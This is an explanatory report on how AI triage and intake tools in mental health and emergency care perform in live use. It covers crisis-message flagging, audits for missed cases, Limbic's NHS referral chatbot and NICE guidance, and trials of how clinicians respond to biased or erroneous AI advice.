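These hours don't reduce the existing workload if staff still read every message, as they did at Cerebral. The patient in crisis waits less, but two people now read the flagged message unless the person who checks the flag also handles it. A service would save reading time only by leaving some unflagged messages unread, and any crisis messages the tool missed would then matter far more.

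The 495 false alarms amount to about five for each crisis caught, well within the 20 that Cerebral's staff were willing to read. Tools that predict from records can fall short of that standard. Vanderbilt University Medical Center ran its suicide risk model as a silent trial, scoring live patients without showing staff the results. One in 23 of the patients it flagged later reported suicidal thoughts, according to VUMC News' *AI tested for alerting clinicians of suicide risk at three VUMC clinics* (2025). Asking a patient about suicide during an appointment takes longer than glancing at a message, so the acceptable number of false alarms may be lower for these tools.

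### Counting the misses

A service sees its false alarms every day. It sees a missed crisis only if somebody else notices it.

Swaminathan and colleagues counted a miss when another member of staff recognised a crisis in an unflagged message and passed it to the crisis team. They assumed every other unflagged message was harmless. Company policy required staff to pass on all crises, which makes this assumption safer, but if both the tool and a hurried member of staff missed a crisis, the message would be counted as correctly unflagged.

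The published count of missed crises is unclear. The error analysis lists 17 misses, including 4 messages that the keyword filter screened out because they used phrases missing from its list, such as "tired of being alive" and "not exist". The description of the live data lists 28 crises that the filter screened out. If 28 is correct, the system as a whole caught about 93% of known crises.

The alternative is an audit, in which clinicians read a random sample of the unflagged messages. In the first row of the table, the tool leaves 9,407 messages unflagged. Suppose clinicians read 1,000 of them and find nothing urgent. If 0.3% of the unflagged messages were really urgent, the chance of reading 1,000 without meeting one would be 0.997 to the power of 1,000, or about 5%. A rate of 0.3% is therefore about the highest that the audit leaves reasonably open. (Statisticians call this the rule of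 three: after n checks that find nothing, the upper 95% limit on the rate is roughly 3 divided by n.)

At that rate, the tool would have missed about 28 urgent messages among the 9,407. Since it caught 98, its sensitivity could be as low as 98 out of 126, or 78%. Fifty hours of reading, at three minutes a message, is therefore not enough to distinguish an excellent tool from a mediocre one. To show by sampling that the tool had missed no more than two, clinicians would need to read about 14,000 messages and find nothing urgent, which is more messages than the service has.

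Services can partly work around this problem. They can combine audits over many months, provided that neither the tool nor the patients change much in that time. They can also sample more heavily just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely. A service using a two-stage tool like Cerebral's would need a separate sample of the messages the keyword filter discards, because those never get a score. Services can also start from known crises, such as overdoses and emergency admissions, and check whether the patient had written beforehand and what the tool did with the message. This last check takes little effort and examines the cases that matter, but it covers only the crises the service learns about.

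### The nearest thing to a live LLM

No published study appears to report live results for an LLM that flags messages, calls or referrals to triage clinicians. Researchers have mostly compared models on existing text. *Cloud vs. On-Premise Large Language Models for Urgent Patient-Portal Message Screening*, for example, tests six LLMs at recognising urgent messages from epilepsy patients. A review, *Large language models in adolescent suicide prevention* (2026), finds that the evidence for LLMs is strongest when they flag signs of risk under supervision, but that it is often unclear who is responsible after an alert.

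The closest published example is Ash, a mental health chatbot from the US company Slingshot AI. Its alerts go to the user, not to a clinician. *Beyond Simulations* (Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that runs alongside the chatbot. One model flags any message that might concern suicide or self-harm, and an LLM then checks the flagged messages. If the LLM confirms the risk, the app shows a banner with crisis resources. Four of the paper's six authors work for Slingshot.

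The audit covered 20,000 real conversations from September and December 2025, all from users who had agreed to share their data. A separate LLM read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians reviewed the conversations that this LLM flagged but the monitor had missed, and confirmed 80 genuine cases. The monitor had caught 456 of the conversations that the LLM flagged. Even if all 456 were genuine, the monitor caught only about 85% of the genuine cases found in the audit. In 77 of the 80 missed cases, the chatbot itself had given the user crisis resources. In the other three, all involving self-harm, the user got none in that conversation.

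One case shows why a classifier that reads messages one at a time can miss signs of risk. A user had set up a private code with the chatbot, in which shapes stood for things like self-harm and colours for how close the user was to acting. When the user later wrote only in code, the monitor did not flag the messages, but the chatbot interpreted them correctly and gave crisis resources. Cerebral's detector, which scores each message on its own, would presumably have missed them too.

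Clinicians' time also limited the audit. In September, clinicians reviewed every conversation that the auditing LLM had flagged in at least one of its four readings. They had 276 conversations to review, of which 45 had been correctly flagged, and the team found the volume unsustainable. In December, the team required flags in at least three of the four readings, which left 68 conversations to review, 35 of them correctly flagged. Repeated readings gave the team a cut-off they could adjust, which an LLM otherwise lacks. This helps only if the readings disagree fairly often, and they rarely did in the 15-chatbot vignette test.

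To check for misses outside the flagged conversations, clinicians read 600 random ones without knowing either system's results. Six contained suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The auditing LLM had flagged those six and five others, and the chatbot had given crisis resources in all six. Stamatis and colleagues used the rule of three to put the upper limit on complete failures at 0.5% of conversations.

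The result is less reassuring than it sounds, because only six of the 600 conversations contained a crisis. With so few cases, the team's confidence interval for the auditing LLM's sensitivity ran from 54% to 100%. Half a percent of 20,000 conversations is 100, and a 1% base rate implies that only about 200 contained a crisis.

### Emergency departments

Most of the evidence from live use in emergency departments also comes from older machine learning. A US health system introduced a triage tool in three departments between May 2021 and April 2023. Andrew Taylor and colleagues, who are not the group that built the Oxford referral model, reported the original before-and-after study. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) have since used the data to estimate the tool's value in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. Their team includes employees of Danaher, a diagnostics company.

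The tool predicts a patient's chance of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It uses the patient's age, sex, vital signs, main complaint, existing medical problems and means of arrival, and each department has its own model. Within seconds, the nurse sees a recommended level from 1 to 5 with reasons, and can choose a different level.

The analysis covers 170,723 visits in the 180 days before and after each launch. The share of patients at levels 4 and 5 rose from 24% to 35%, and the share at level 3, where people tend to wait longest, fell from 49% to 40%. Patients at levels 4 and 5 often go to a fast track, which frees beds for others. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute 15.6 of those 19 minutes to the tool after adjusting for other differences.

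The departments also saw 9.6% more patients without extra staff or space. Levin and colleagues attribute this to the time saved, but the study ran during a pandemic that was changing how many people came to hospital, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. Their paper covers patient flow and finances, and faster care does not necessarily mean more accurate triage. Moving patients from level 3 to level 4 is only an improvement if they could safely wait.

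The extra visits added $12.6 million to the departments' operating margin if the hospital counts most costs as fixed, or $0.9 million if it assumes each visit costs the same however efficiently staff handle it.

As built, the tool would offer little help with a suicidal patient. It recommends level 1 or 2 only if the predicted chance of critical care or emergency surgery is high enough, and sorts everyone else into levels 3 to 5 by their predicted chance of admission. A physically healthy person with a suicide plan is unlikely to need surgery or intensive care, so the tool would probably suggest level 3 at best, and the nurse would have to overrule it.

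For emergency triage more widely, Ashour and El-Banna estimated in their October 2026 review that AI could prevent 12 to 38 missed cases of critical illness per 10,000 visits while adding 45 to 120 false escalations. That is three or four false escalations for each miss avoided, a good ratio by the standard of Cerebral's staff. But the figures come from a model with assumed base rates and cut-offs, not from observations in a department, and they concern critical illness rather than psychiatric crises.

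One live study, *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), reports patient outcomes. It randomised 18,000 adults in a busy emergency department to the commercial system Infermedica or one of two standard triage scales. The odds of dying in the department were 61% lower with Infermedica than with the Manchester Triage System, and complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%. Changing the order in which patients are seen would not normally be expected to prevent more than half of deaths. Because the effect is so large and the paper has only one author, it would be unwise to rely on the result until another hospital has repeated it.

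### After the flag

A flag helps a patient only after someone makes contact. NeuroFlow's users got crisis resources within minutes and a follow-up from a response team within hours, according to Healio's *Natural language processing could detect suicide risk missed by typical screenings* (2024). The best figures on how often such contact succeeds come from Spring Health, a US company that provides mental health care through employers. Its flags come from questionnaires, not AI, but the follow-up would be much the same after a flag from an LLM.

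*Crisis Outreach, Treatment Engagement, and Outcomes after Suicide Risk Screenings* (Graupensperger, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2025) followed 6,131 people who had reported suicidal thoughts and were not already in treatment with the company. Anyone with intent, a plan or suicidal behaviour counted as at immediate risk. The company tells these people to expect a call within two hours. If they don't answer, a clinician leaves a voicemail, sends an email and rings again within 10 to 50 minutes, then tries their emergency contact and, if necessary, asks the emergency services to check on them. People at lower risk can expect a call within 24 hours.

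Although a crisis team worked round the clock, staff spoke to only 49% of flagged people within 24 hours. They reached 71% of those at immediate risk and 39% of the rest. Nearly all successful contacts came within the first 10 hours.

For many services, reaching people in crisis may be a bigger obstacle than detecting them. Suppose 100 people in crisis write to a service whose tool catches 90 of them, and staff reach 71% of those flagged, or 64 people. Raising the tool's sensitivity to 98% would increase the number reached to 70, while raising the contact rate to 80% instead would increase it to 72. People who have just sent a message may be easier to reach than those who have filled in a form, since staff can reply in the same chat, but Cerebral's team did not publish how often patients answered.

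The people whom Spring Health reached started treatment about a week sooner than those it did not reach, and 17.0% of them reported suicidal thoughts again within six months, compared with 22.6% of the others. But the two groups were not assigned at random. People who answer the phone may already be more willing to accept help, and those who were more optimistic about treatment were easier to reach. Graupensperger and colleagues adjusted for that optimism, age, gender and level of risk, but they could not adjust for everything that makes a person answer a call. They had no data on suicide attempts or deaths, and most of them work for Spring Health.

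## Intake assistants and clinician time

Intake assistants are chatbots that question patients before a first appointment. Unlike tools that only read messages, they can ask directly about suicidal thoughts. They also take over work that clinicians otherwise do during the appointment, and the companies that sell them promote them partly as a way to save time.

The best-studied example is Limbic Access, a chatbot that people in England use to refer themselves to NHS Talking Therapies. Its maker, Limbic, says it has assessed over 500,000 patients and served 45% of Talking Therapies services. Most of these patients have depression or anxiety and can wait days or weeks, so the main task is to match them to the right appointment and treatment, and spotting emergencies is a smaller part.

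### From first click to assessment

*Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* (Rollwage et al., 2023) describes an intake chatbot that opens on the service's website, checks the patient's age and location, and redirects anyone who is ineligible. It then collects contact details and demographic information, which is enough to make a referral. Patients can then stop or continue to clinical questions, and about 97% continue.

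The clinical part includes a free-text description of the problem and three standard questionnaires. The PHQ-9 scores depression, the GAD-7 scores anxiety, and the Work and Social Adjustment Scale measures how far the problem interferes with daily life. The ninth question of the PHQ-9 asks about thoughts of being better off dead or of self-harm. The service needs that answer to choose the right type of appointment, so patients can book their own assessment in its calendar only after finishing the clinical questions.

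Limbic Access and a rival, Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant, alert clinical staff if an answer suggests risk, according to *Supporting documents for consultation* (2025) from NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technologies. Wysa's software also searches free text for phrases that suggest self-harm or domestic violence. A clinician should then contact the person, check that they are safe and find the right service. How soon that happens depends on who is working. Wysa says that over a third of people complete its questions outside office hours, and the ten-minute responses at Cerebral were possible only because specialists were watching for flags. In a Limbic survey of 17,931 users, 0.8% (about 140 people) called the process unhelpful and wrote that they needed a human's attention immediately.

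The clinician receives a report with the patient's main concerns, risk level, questionnaire scores and likely problems. The assessment is often a phone call of 45 to 60 minutes. The NHS manual for Talking Therapies tells services not to assign a problem label, such as "social anxiety", until a clinician has done the full assessment.

### Which parts use a language model

The parts of the intake chatbot Limbic Access that researchers have tested probably do not use an LLM. NICE's description of the product does not mention one. The current version uses a machine-learning classifier to predict the patient's most likely problem from their earlier answers, and the chatbot then asks them to complete up to two more questionnaires on specific anxiety disorders. The version in the two main published studies did not have this classifier.

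Limbic uses generative AI in Limbic Care, a separate product that gives patients therapy exercises, according to Silicon Canals' *First Real-World Multisite Study Shows GenAI-Powered Mental Health Treatment Outperforms Standard*. Limbic's *Our Science* describes a "Limbic Layer" behind all its products, and the company's GitHub page has code for a 2025 paper on a "cognitive layer" for LLMs, so an LLM may play some part in Limbic Access today. The results below are evidence about collecting structured information early, which an ordinary web form could also do to some extent.

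### 64,862 patients in nine services

Rollwage and colleagues studied everyone referred to nine Talking Therapies services run by Everyturn Mental Health between November 2021 and August 2022. Of these patients, 21,568 came through the chatbot and 43,294 came by phone, web form, family doctor or another primary care service. The team also compared the 20,860 chatbot users who answered all the clinical questions with the 686 who did not.

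| Outcome | Chatbot | Other routes | Chatbot, questions answered | Chatbot, questions not completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of assessment | 41.6 min | 54.4 min | 40.6 min | 52.8 min |
| Wait for assessment | 15.2 days | 17.4 days | 15.0 days | 20.2 days |
| Wait for first treatment | 75.6 days | 80.6 days | No significant difference | |
| Drop-out | 21.9% | 26.7% | No significant difference | |
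| Change of treatment level | 5.8% | 10.5% | No significant difference | |
| Recovery | 58.0% | 27.4% | 58.7% | 46.9% |

A change of treatment level means the service moved a patient to more or less intensive treatment, which the team takes as a sign that the first choice was wrong. Recovery means the patient's symptom scores fell by a set margin and ended below the clinical threshold.

The saving of 12.7 minutes per assessment seems to come from the clinical answers, since chatbot users who did not complete the questions had assessments almost as long as everyone else's. But the services also used the answers to book shorter appointments for simpler cases, so part of the saving may reflect shorter appointments rather than faster work. Wysa reports a similar arrangement at one service, which booked 30 minutes instead of the standard 60 for 91% of the people who had answered all its clinical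 questions.

Limbic told NICE that about 8.5 of the minutes saved came from not having to collect routine data, and 4.2 from better preparation, helped by the classifier's suggestions. Those suggestions cannot have contributed, because the version in the study had no classifier.

Direct booking probably explains the shorter wait for an assessment. Chatbot users who did not finish the questions could not book directly, and they waited longer than people who came by other routes. Chatbot users and the comparison group also shared the same services' appointments. If a chatbot user takes an early slot, someone else has to take a later one, so part of the 2.2-day difference could be a longer wait for the comparison group.

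The study's figures suggest that the referral tool did not double the recovery rate. Chatbot users who did not complete the clinical questions still recovered 46.9% of the time, 19.5 points more often than patients from other routes, although their clinicians had little or no extra information. The clinical answers could therefore explain at most about 12 points of the gap in recovery rates. That estimate is uncertain because only 153 of the patients who had left questions unanswered finished treatment during the study.

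Selection is the most likely explanation for much of the remaining difference. People who start a referral themselves and work through a long set of questions may be more motivated than people whose doctor refers them. The team adjusted for severity, but measured it by the level of treatment the service had assigned, which is a result of the assessment. They had no individual data on age, sex or ethnicity for the comparison group.

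Rollwage and colleagues call selection a "highly unlikely" explanation and cite a related study of 58,475 patients in 18 services that used the chatbot. Limbic's *Conversational AI facilitates mental health assessments* reports that the chatbot was associated with better recovery rates when the researchers compared whole services. The argument is that if the chatbot only attracted patients who were going to recover anyway, each service's overall recovery rate would not change.

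This is a good argument if the chatbot only moves patients from one route to another. But if it also brings in new patients with milder problems, a service's recovery rate can rise without anyone doing better than they would have before. This is plausible, because chatbot users in the nine services were slightly less severely ill on average.

Seven of the eight authors held shares in Limbic, and six of them were also employees. People with a financial interest therefore chose the comparisons and adjustments. This doesn't make the figures wrong, but privacy rules prevent the authors from sharing the patient data for others to reanalyse.

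### More referrals, and from whom

A second Limbic study avoids some of these problems by counting all the referrals a service receives. *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment* (Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2024) uses public NHS data on 129,400 patients in 28 services. It compares the change in referrals at services that introduced the chatbot with the change at matched services that did not. Referrals grew by 15% in the services with the chatbot and 6% in the others.

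The difference was larger for some groups that are underrepresented in Talking Therapies. Referrals of Asian patients rose by 39% with the chatbot and 8% without it, and referrals of Black patients rose by 40% and 4%. Referrals of non-binary patients rose by 179% with the chatbot and fell by 5% without it. The estimate for non-binary patients is less precise than the others, with an odds ratio of 2.95 and a confidence interval from 2.1 to 4.2 (Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, 2026, *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*).

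Comments from 42,332 users offer some explanation. About 12% of users from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human as a positive, compared with 9% of men and women. Asian and Black users wrote more often than white users that the process had helped them realise they needed treatment (15% and 10%). But people left these comments after finishing a referral, so they exclude anyone who gave up halfway.

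The count includes every route, so patients' choice of route can't distort this comparison. Services' choices still could, because those that buy a chatbot may also advertise more or redesign their websites at the same time, and the researchers could not adjust for that. Limbic's staff wrote this study too, but they have published the data and analysis code, so outsiders can check it.

In its summary, the company claims more than the results support. It says the chatbot allowed about 33,000 additional people "to find their way into treatment", which is 15% of the 220,000 patients who had used it by then. That calculation includes the 6% growth that happened without the chatbot. Using the nine-point difference would give about 20,000, and these would be referrals, not people who started treatment.

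### The randomised trial

Limbic has also registered a randomised trial in which both groups use Limbic Access and only one also gets the classifier and its extra anxiety questionnaires. The trial will therefore not show whether the chatbot is better than a phone call or a web form. It excludes people in crisis. The registry entry copied in Syfrah's *NCT05495126* (2022) gives a target of 5,400 participants and a completion date of December 2025, and lists no results.

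Full results do not appear to be public. In early figures that Limbic gave NICE, clinicians identified specific anxiety disorders more often when patients had used the version with the classifier. The classifier may have improved diagnosis, or clinicians may tend to find the disorder that a questionnaire has just suggested.

One trial compares Wysa's tool with other referral methods, and the length of the clinical assessment is one of its main outcomes. However, the trial planned to include only 100 patients, and it tests Wysa's therapy tools as well as the referral assistant.

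### What NICE allows

In July 2025, NICE allowed Talking Therapies services to use Limbic Access and Wysa's assistant for three years with people aged 16 and over, while the companies collect more evidence. NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025) is an early value assessment, a type of guidance for products that look promising but have limited evidence. The companies must have the necessary regulatory approvals and confirm each year that the research is on track. NICE can withdraw the guidance if they don't meet these conditions, and will decide at the end of the three years whether services should adopt the tools routinely.

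NICE's permission covers using the tools to gather information for a clinician. Its assessment did not cover suggesting a diagnosis, so NICE has not endorsed the part of Limbic Access that predicts a patient's problem. The committee considered the tools low-risk because a clinician still assesses the patient and patients can still refer themselves in other ways.

NICE's reviewers, a University of Liverpool group that includes Fleeman, found 13 sources, only two of which were peer-reviewed studies. Those two were the Limbic studies described above, which tested the older version. The reviewers gave their lowest rating to the evidence on whether the tools collect accurate information and whether they make the clinical assessment more accurate. Limbic reports about 93% accuracy, but only for the classifier's predictions. The experts the reviewers consulted could not clearly define accuracy for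 either the information or the assessment.

NICE also wants evidence on how the tools affect clinical decisions. Clinical and patient experts on the committee worried that the software might present information selectively and lead a clinician to the wrong diagnosis. Limbic says its suggestions do not appear to bias clinicians, and cites a test with 40 clinicians in which the suggestion was right in 20 cases and wrong in the other 20. The reviewers treated those results as outside their scope.

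Other gaps include the effect on administrative work, the net time saved, and the costs of training and safety checks. The reviewers found no reports of harm, but also no study that had tried to measure it. Neither Limbic study reports how many at-risk people the chatbot missed, or how quickly staff responded to its alerts.

Intake assistants are cheap enough that even a small benefit could justify them. Limbic charges between £4.20 and £6.59 per referral, depending on volume. An assessment costs the NHS about £186, or £3.10 a minute if it lasts an hour, so saving just over two minutes would cover the highest fee. But the service only benefits if it can use the time saved.

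### Two newer projects

The NHS is also building an intake tool into the NHS App for all health problems, including mental health. Patients type in their problem, answer follow-up questions and sometimes send photos. The tool writes a summary to help a clinician decide on priority, and the practice contacts the patient by phone or text. In a pilot at one general practice in Sussex, reported in July 2026, phone queue volumes fell by 29%, according to HTN's *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*. The NHS plans to offer the tool to more than 200,000 patients in London over the following year and to all app users by April 2028.

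The 29% figure shows that fewer people were queuing on the phone, but not that they saw a clinician sooner. Nor does it show that the practice had less work, since somebody still has to read the summaries and reply. HTN gives no results on how accurately the tool helps staff set priorities, and none for mental health patients, for whom a missed detail may be more dangerous than a long phone queue.

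Johns Hopkins in Baltimore is developing PhippsBot, a chatbot for psychiatric intake interviews, which can take several hours. *Psychiatry Department Leads on Setting High AI Standards* (Johns Hopkins Medicine, 2026) describes a tool that asks patients about their history by text, follows up on inconsistencies and writes a report for the psychiatrist to read before the interview. This is harder than administering standard questionnaires, and an LLM would suit it, although the hospital does not specify the type of AI. The developers say PhippsBot will not give advice or make decisions.

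PhippsBot could save more time per patient than Limbic Access because the interviews are much longer. It could also lose more information, because psychiatrists notice hesitation, confusion or an answer that contradicts one from 15 minutes earlier, and some of that may not come through in a typed chat or a summary. The hospital has not published any results on accuracy, safety or time saved.

### Why saved minutes may not shorten waits

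NICE does not expect the time saved to lead to more appointments. Its experts want clinicians to spend that time having a better conversation about the patient's problems, rather than shortening the assessment. That could improve care, but each clinician would still do the same number of assessments. Two of the experts the reviewers consulted disagreed that the tools could shorten the wait for a first appointment.

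Some of the saved time also goes to other work. In Limbic's data, 38 clinicians spent an average of about two minutes reading the chatbot's information. If more than two weeks pass between referral and assessment, the service should repeat the PHQ-9 and GAD-7. Chatbot users waited an average of 15.2 days, so many of them would have to answer the questions again. Limbic estimates that collecting such questionnaires in an assessment takes 4.6 minutes.

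The remaining minutes are hard to use. A clinician who finishes each of four assessments 12 minutes early has 48 spare minutes that day, but no single gap is long enough for another patient. To fit in another patient, the service would have to book shorter appointments in advance, and some patients would then run out of time.

A chatbot that makes it easier to ask for help also brings in more people. Suppose a service carries out 1,000 assessments a year, and a third of those patients switch to the chatbot. If this shortens each of their assessments by 12.7 minutes, the service saves about 71 hours. If the chatbot also raises referrals by 9%, the 90 extra patients need about 62 hours of assessment at 41.6 minutes each. The net saving is about 8 hours a year, and two extra minutes of reading for each of the 423 chatbot referrals would take 14 hours. The service would help more people, but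 the queue would not be shorter.

The extra patients also need treatment, and most of the wait comes between assessment and the first session. Chatbot users who went on to treatment waited an average of 75.6 days from referral to the first session, while the average wait for an assessment was 15.2 days. The remaining two months or so depend mainly on how many therapists are free, so to shorten that wait the service would have to move staff time from assessment into therapy.

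## How clinicians respond to a tool's advice

NICE considered intake assistants low-risk partly because a clinician still assesses every patient, and most of the tools described so far leave the final decision to a clinician. This protects patients only if clinicians use the advice well. They may ignore it, follow it when it is right, or follow it when it is wrong, so a service cannot predict how accurate its staff will be with a tool from the tool's accuracy alone.

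### Better or worse together

Suppose a service receives 100 urgent referrals. A clinician working alone would recognise 80 of them as urgent, and so would a tool. If their errors are unrelated, the referrals divide like this:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician right | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Clinician wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The tool's advice should make no difference to the 64 referrals that the clinician and the tool both get right, or to the 4 that both get wrong. Of the other 32, the advice could correct the clinician's mistake in 16 and lead the clinician away from a correct judgement in 16.

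| How the clinician responds | Mistakes corrected | Correct judgements abandoned | Urgent referrals caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the tool | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 80 |
| Always follows the tool | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 80 |
| Usually follows it only when it is right | 12 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 88 |
| Usually follows it only when it is wrong | 4 of 16 | 12 of 16 | 72 |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. When a referral is urgent, a high rating is correct and a low one is wrong, but a clinician with a full list may accept the low rating with relief and dispute the high one.

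The possible gain also shrinks if the clinician and the tool tend to miss the same people, a problem that *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes to audit. If 12 of the clinician's 20 misses were also the tool's, even perfect use of the advice would catch only 88 referrals instead of 96. The chatbots in the psychiatric vignette test underrated people who could not look after themselves but had no suicide plan. A clinician with the same habit would get no help from the chatbots with these patients.

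In general medicine, clinicians with an LLM often fail to get the full benefit of its accuracy. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with access to GPT-4 to physicians with conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later trials. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better but took longer, and did not clearly do better than GPT-4 alone. In the other, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues), 70 clinicians used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both groups did better than clinicians with conventional resources, but again not clearly better than the AI alone.

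These trials mostly measure average performance on written cases. They provide little evidence about what happens when the advice is wrong and the clinician has to catch the error.

### Instructions and flags

Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, tested how people respond to a tool's advice in mental health crises. They recruited 438 clinicians from hospitals in the United States and Canada and 516 lay people. Each participant read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis hotline, all about a man in a mental health emergency, and chose whether to send medical help or call the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent.

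The team randomly varied whether each man was white or African-American, and whether the summary mentioned that he was Muslim. One group of participants decided without advice, and the other four saw advice from a language model. The model was either unbiased or biased, and its output appeared either as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or as a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"). When the model favoured medical help, the flag groups saw no flag.

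The biased model was much more likely to suggest calling the police if the man was African-American or Muslim. The team made it by fine-tuning GPT-2, an early LLM, on only 2,000 short example sentences.

The table gives odds ratios for calling the police. A ratio of 1 means that the man's race or religion made no difference, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Advice | Clinicians, African-American men | Clinicians, Muslim men | Lay people, African-American men | Lay people, Muslim men |
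|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.73 |
| Unbiased instruction | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| Biased instruction | 1.54* | 1.49* | 1.55* | 1.72* |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.01 | 1.14 | 0.78 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.83 |

Only the biased instructions produced a significant difference, and the effect was about as large for clinicians as for lay people. If a clinician would call the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean calling them for about 40% of African-American men in the same situation.

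Adam and colleagues conclude that neutral wording lets people keep their own unbiased judgement. The evidence for this is good but less clear than it looks in the table, because they analysed each group separately and the confidence intervals for African-American men under the biased instruction (1.06 to 2.25) and the biased flag (0.76 to 1.65) overlap a lot. The results for how closely clinicians followed the biased model are more convincing. An instruction to call the police multiplied their odds of doing so by 2.82, while a flag for violence had no significant effect (odds ratio 0.87), and the confidence intervals for these two estimates do not overlap.

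The neutral wording weakened good advice as well as bad. When the model was unbiased, an instruction to call the police multiplied clinicians' odds of doing so by 2.74, while a flag multiplied them by only 1.57. Adam and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because there were too many to be believable. If so, the flags limited the effect of the bias partly because it was crude, and a subtler bias might have influenced clinicians.

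The participants without advice may also have been less fair than they appeared. The summaries stated race and religion outright, for example by explaining that a man had not been drinking because he was a practising Muslim. Adam and colleagues accept that a name, a voice or a photograph might have brought out prejudices that the text did not. The experiment measured whether decisions differed between groups of men, not whether each decision was right.

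For a triage tool, the experiment supports wording that states what the software found and leaves the response to the clinician. "Mentions saving up tablets; missed last two appointments" is closer to a flag, while "Code C, within 24 hours" is closer to an instruction. The first also gives the clinician details to check, but staff can easily overlook an unobtrusive flag.

### Alerts that interrupt

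*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of how to present a suicide risk alert. Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee ran the trial in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask every patient about suicide. The alert relies on a statistical model, not an LLM. When a patient checks in, the model uses diagnoses, prescriptions, past visits and demographic details to estimate the chance of a suicide attempt in the next 30 days. Vanderbilt had already tested the model without showing clinicians its predictions.

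From August 2022 to February 2023, the model scored 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) at or above the 2% cut-off. The software randomly assigned each of these visits to one of two alerts. In one group, a window popped up and the clinician had to deal with it. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a side panel of the patient's record, and the clinician could hover over them to open the same window.

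| | Pop-up (289 visits) | Side panel (307 visits) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Notes recorded an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The pop-up clearly got more attention, but clinicians chose to assess the patient after only 42% of pop-ups. In nearly half of the visits where they chose to, the notes contain no assessment, though some clinicians may have assessed the patient without recording it.

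A year earlier, staff in the same clinics had recorded an assessment in 8% of visits by patients with similar scores, a higher rate than in the side-panel group. The side panel is unlikely to have done worse than no alert. The difference probably arose because the trial counted only visits in which the clinician had first clicked to assess, since all 11 recorded assessments in the side-panel group came from the 12 visits with a click. If so, some clinicians in that group may have asked about suicide without using the alert, and the true gap between the two designs is smaller than it appears in the table.

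Walsh and colleagues discuss the burden of interruptions but did not measure it. The main worry is alert fatigue, in which people who see too many warnings start to dismiss them unread. The trial was a weak test of this, because 71 clinicians saw 289 pop-ups in six months, or about four each. A nurse working through a triage inbox could see that many in an hour, and the trial gives no evidence that 42% of alerts would still lead to action at that rate. Clinicians left only 40 comments, and in 4 of them they called the alert inappropriate for the patient.

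The trial also could not show whether asking more patients prevented any harm, because the team found no recorded suicidal thoughts or attempts in either group within 30 days. The model had estimated an average risk of about 3.4% per patient, which implies around 19 attempts among the 561 patients. Some attempts may have gone unrecorded, but the estimates were probably far too high for these clinics. The team had warned in its earlier study of 77,973 patients, *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model* (Walsh, Johnson and colleagues, 2021), that the model needs recalibrating before it moves to a new setting.

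*Study protocol for a stepped-wedge, randomized controlled trial* describes a larger trial that will test a suicide risk model among behavioural health patients in three health systems. In usual care there, a patient who denies suicidal thoughts on the PHQ-9 may get no further assessment. A clinician who acts on the risk score could ask again.

### Planted errors

The Vanderbilt clinicians mostly passed over advice, but other experiments have found clinicians following it too readily. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on LLMs, which included how to evaluate their output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians,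 the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

Physicians who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received a set containing errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted gap was 14 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Since only half of the cases contained errors, the gap on those cases may have been closer to 28 points. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

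The course did not fully protect the physicians from bad advice, but the trial does not show that they would have done better without the tool, because both groups had ChatGPT and the comparison was between good and bad advice. The error rate, one in every two cases, was also far higher than a service would tolerate. However, clinicians may find it harder to doubt wrong advice from a tool that is usually right.

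*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

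*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* notes that people defer more to software when its output is harder to verify, so deference may be a greater problem in triage than in radiology. A radiologist can look at the image again, but a clinician reading a referral letter about someone they have never met can verify an urgency rating only by phoning people or searching old notes, which is the work the tool is meant to save.

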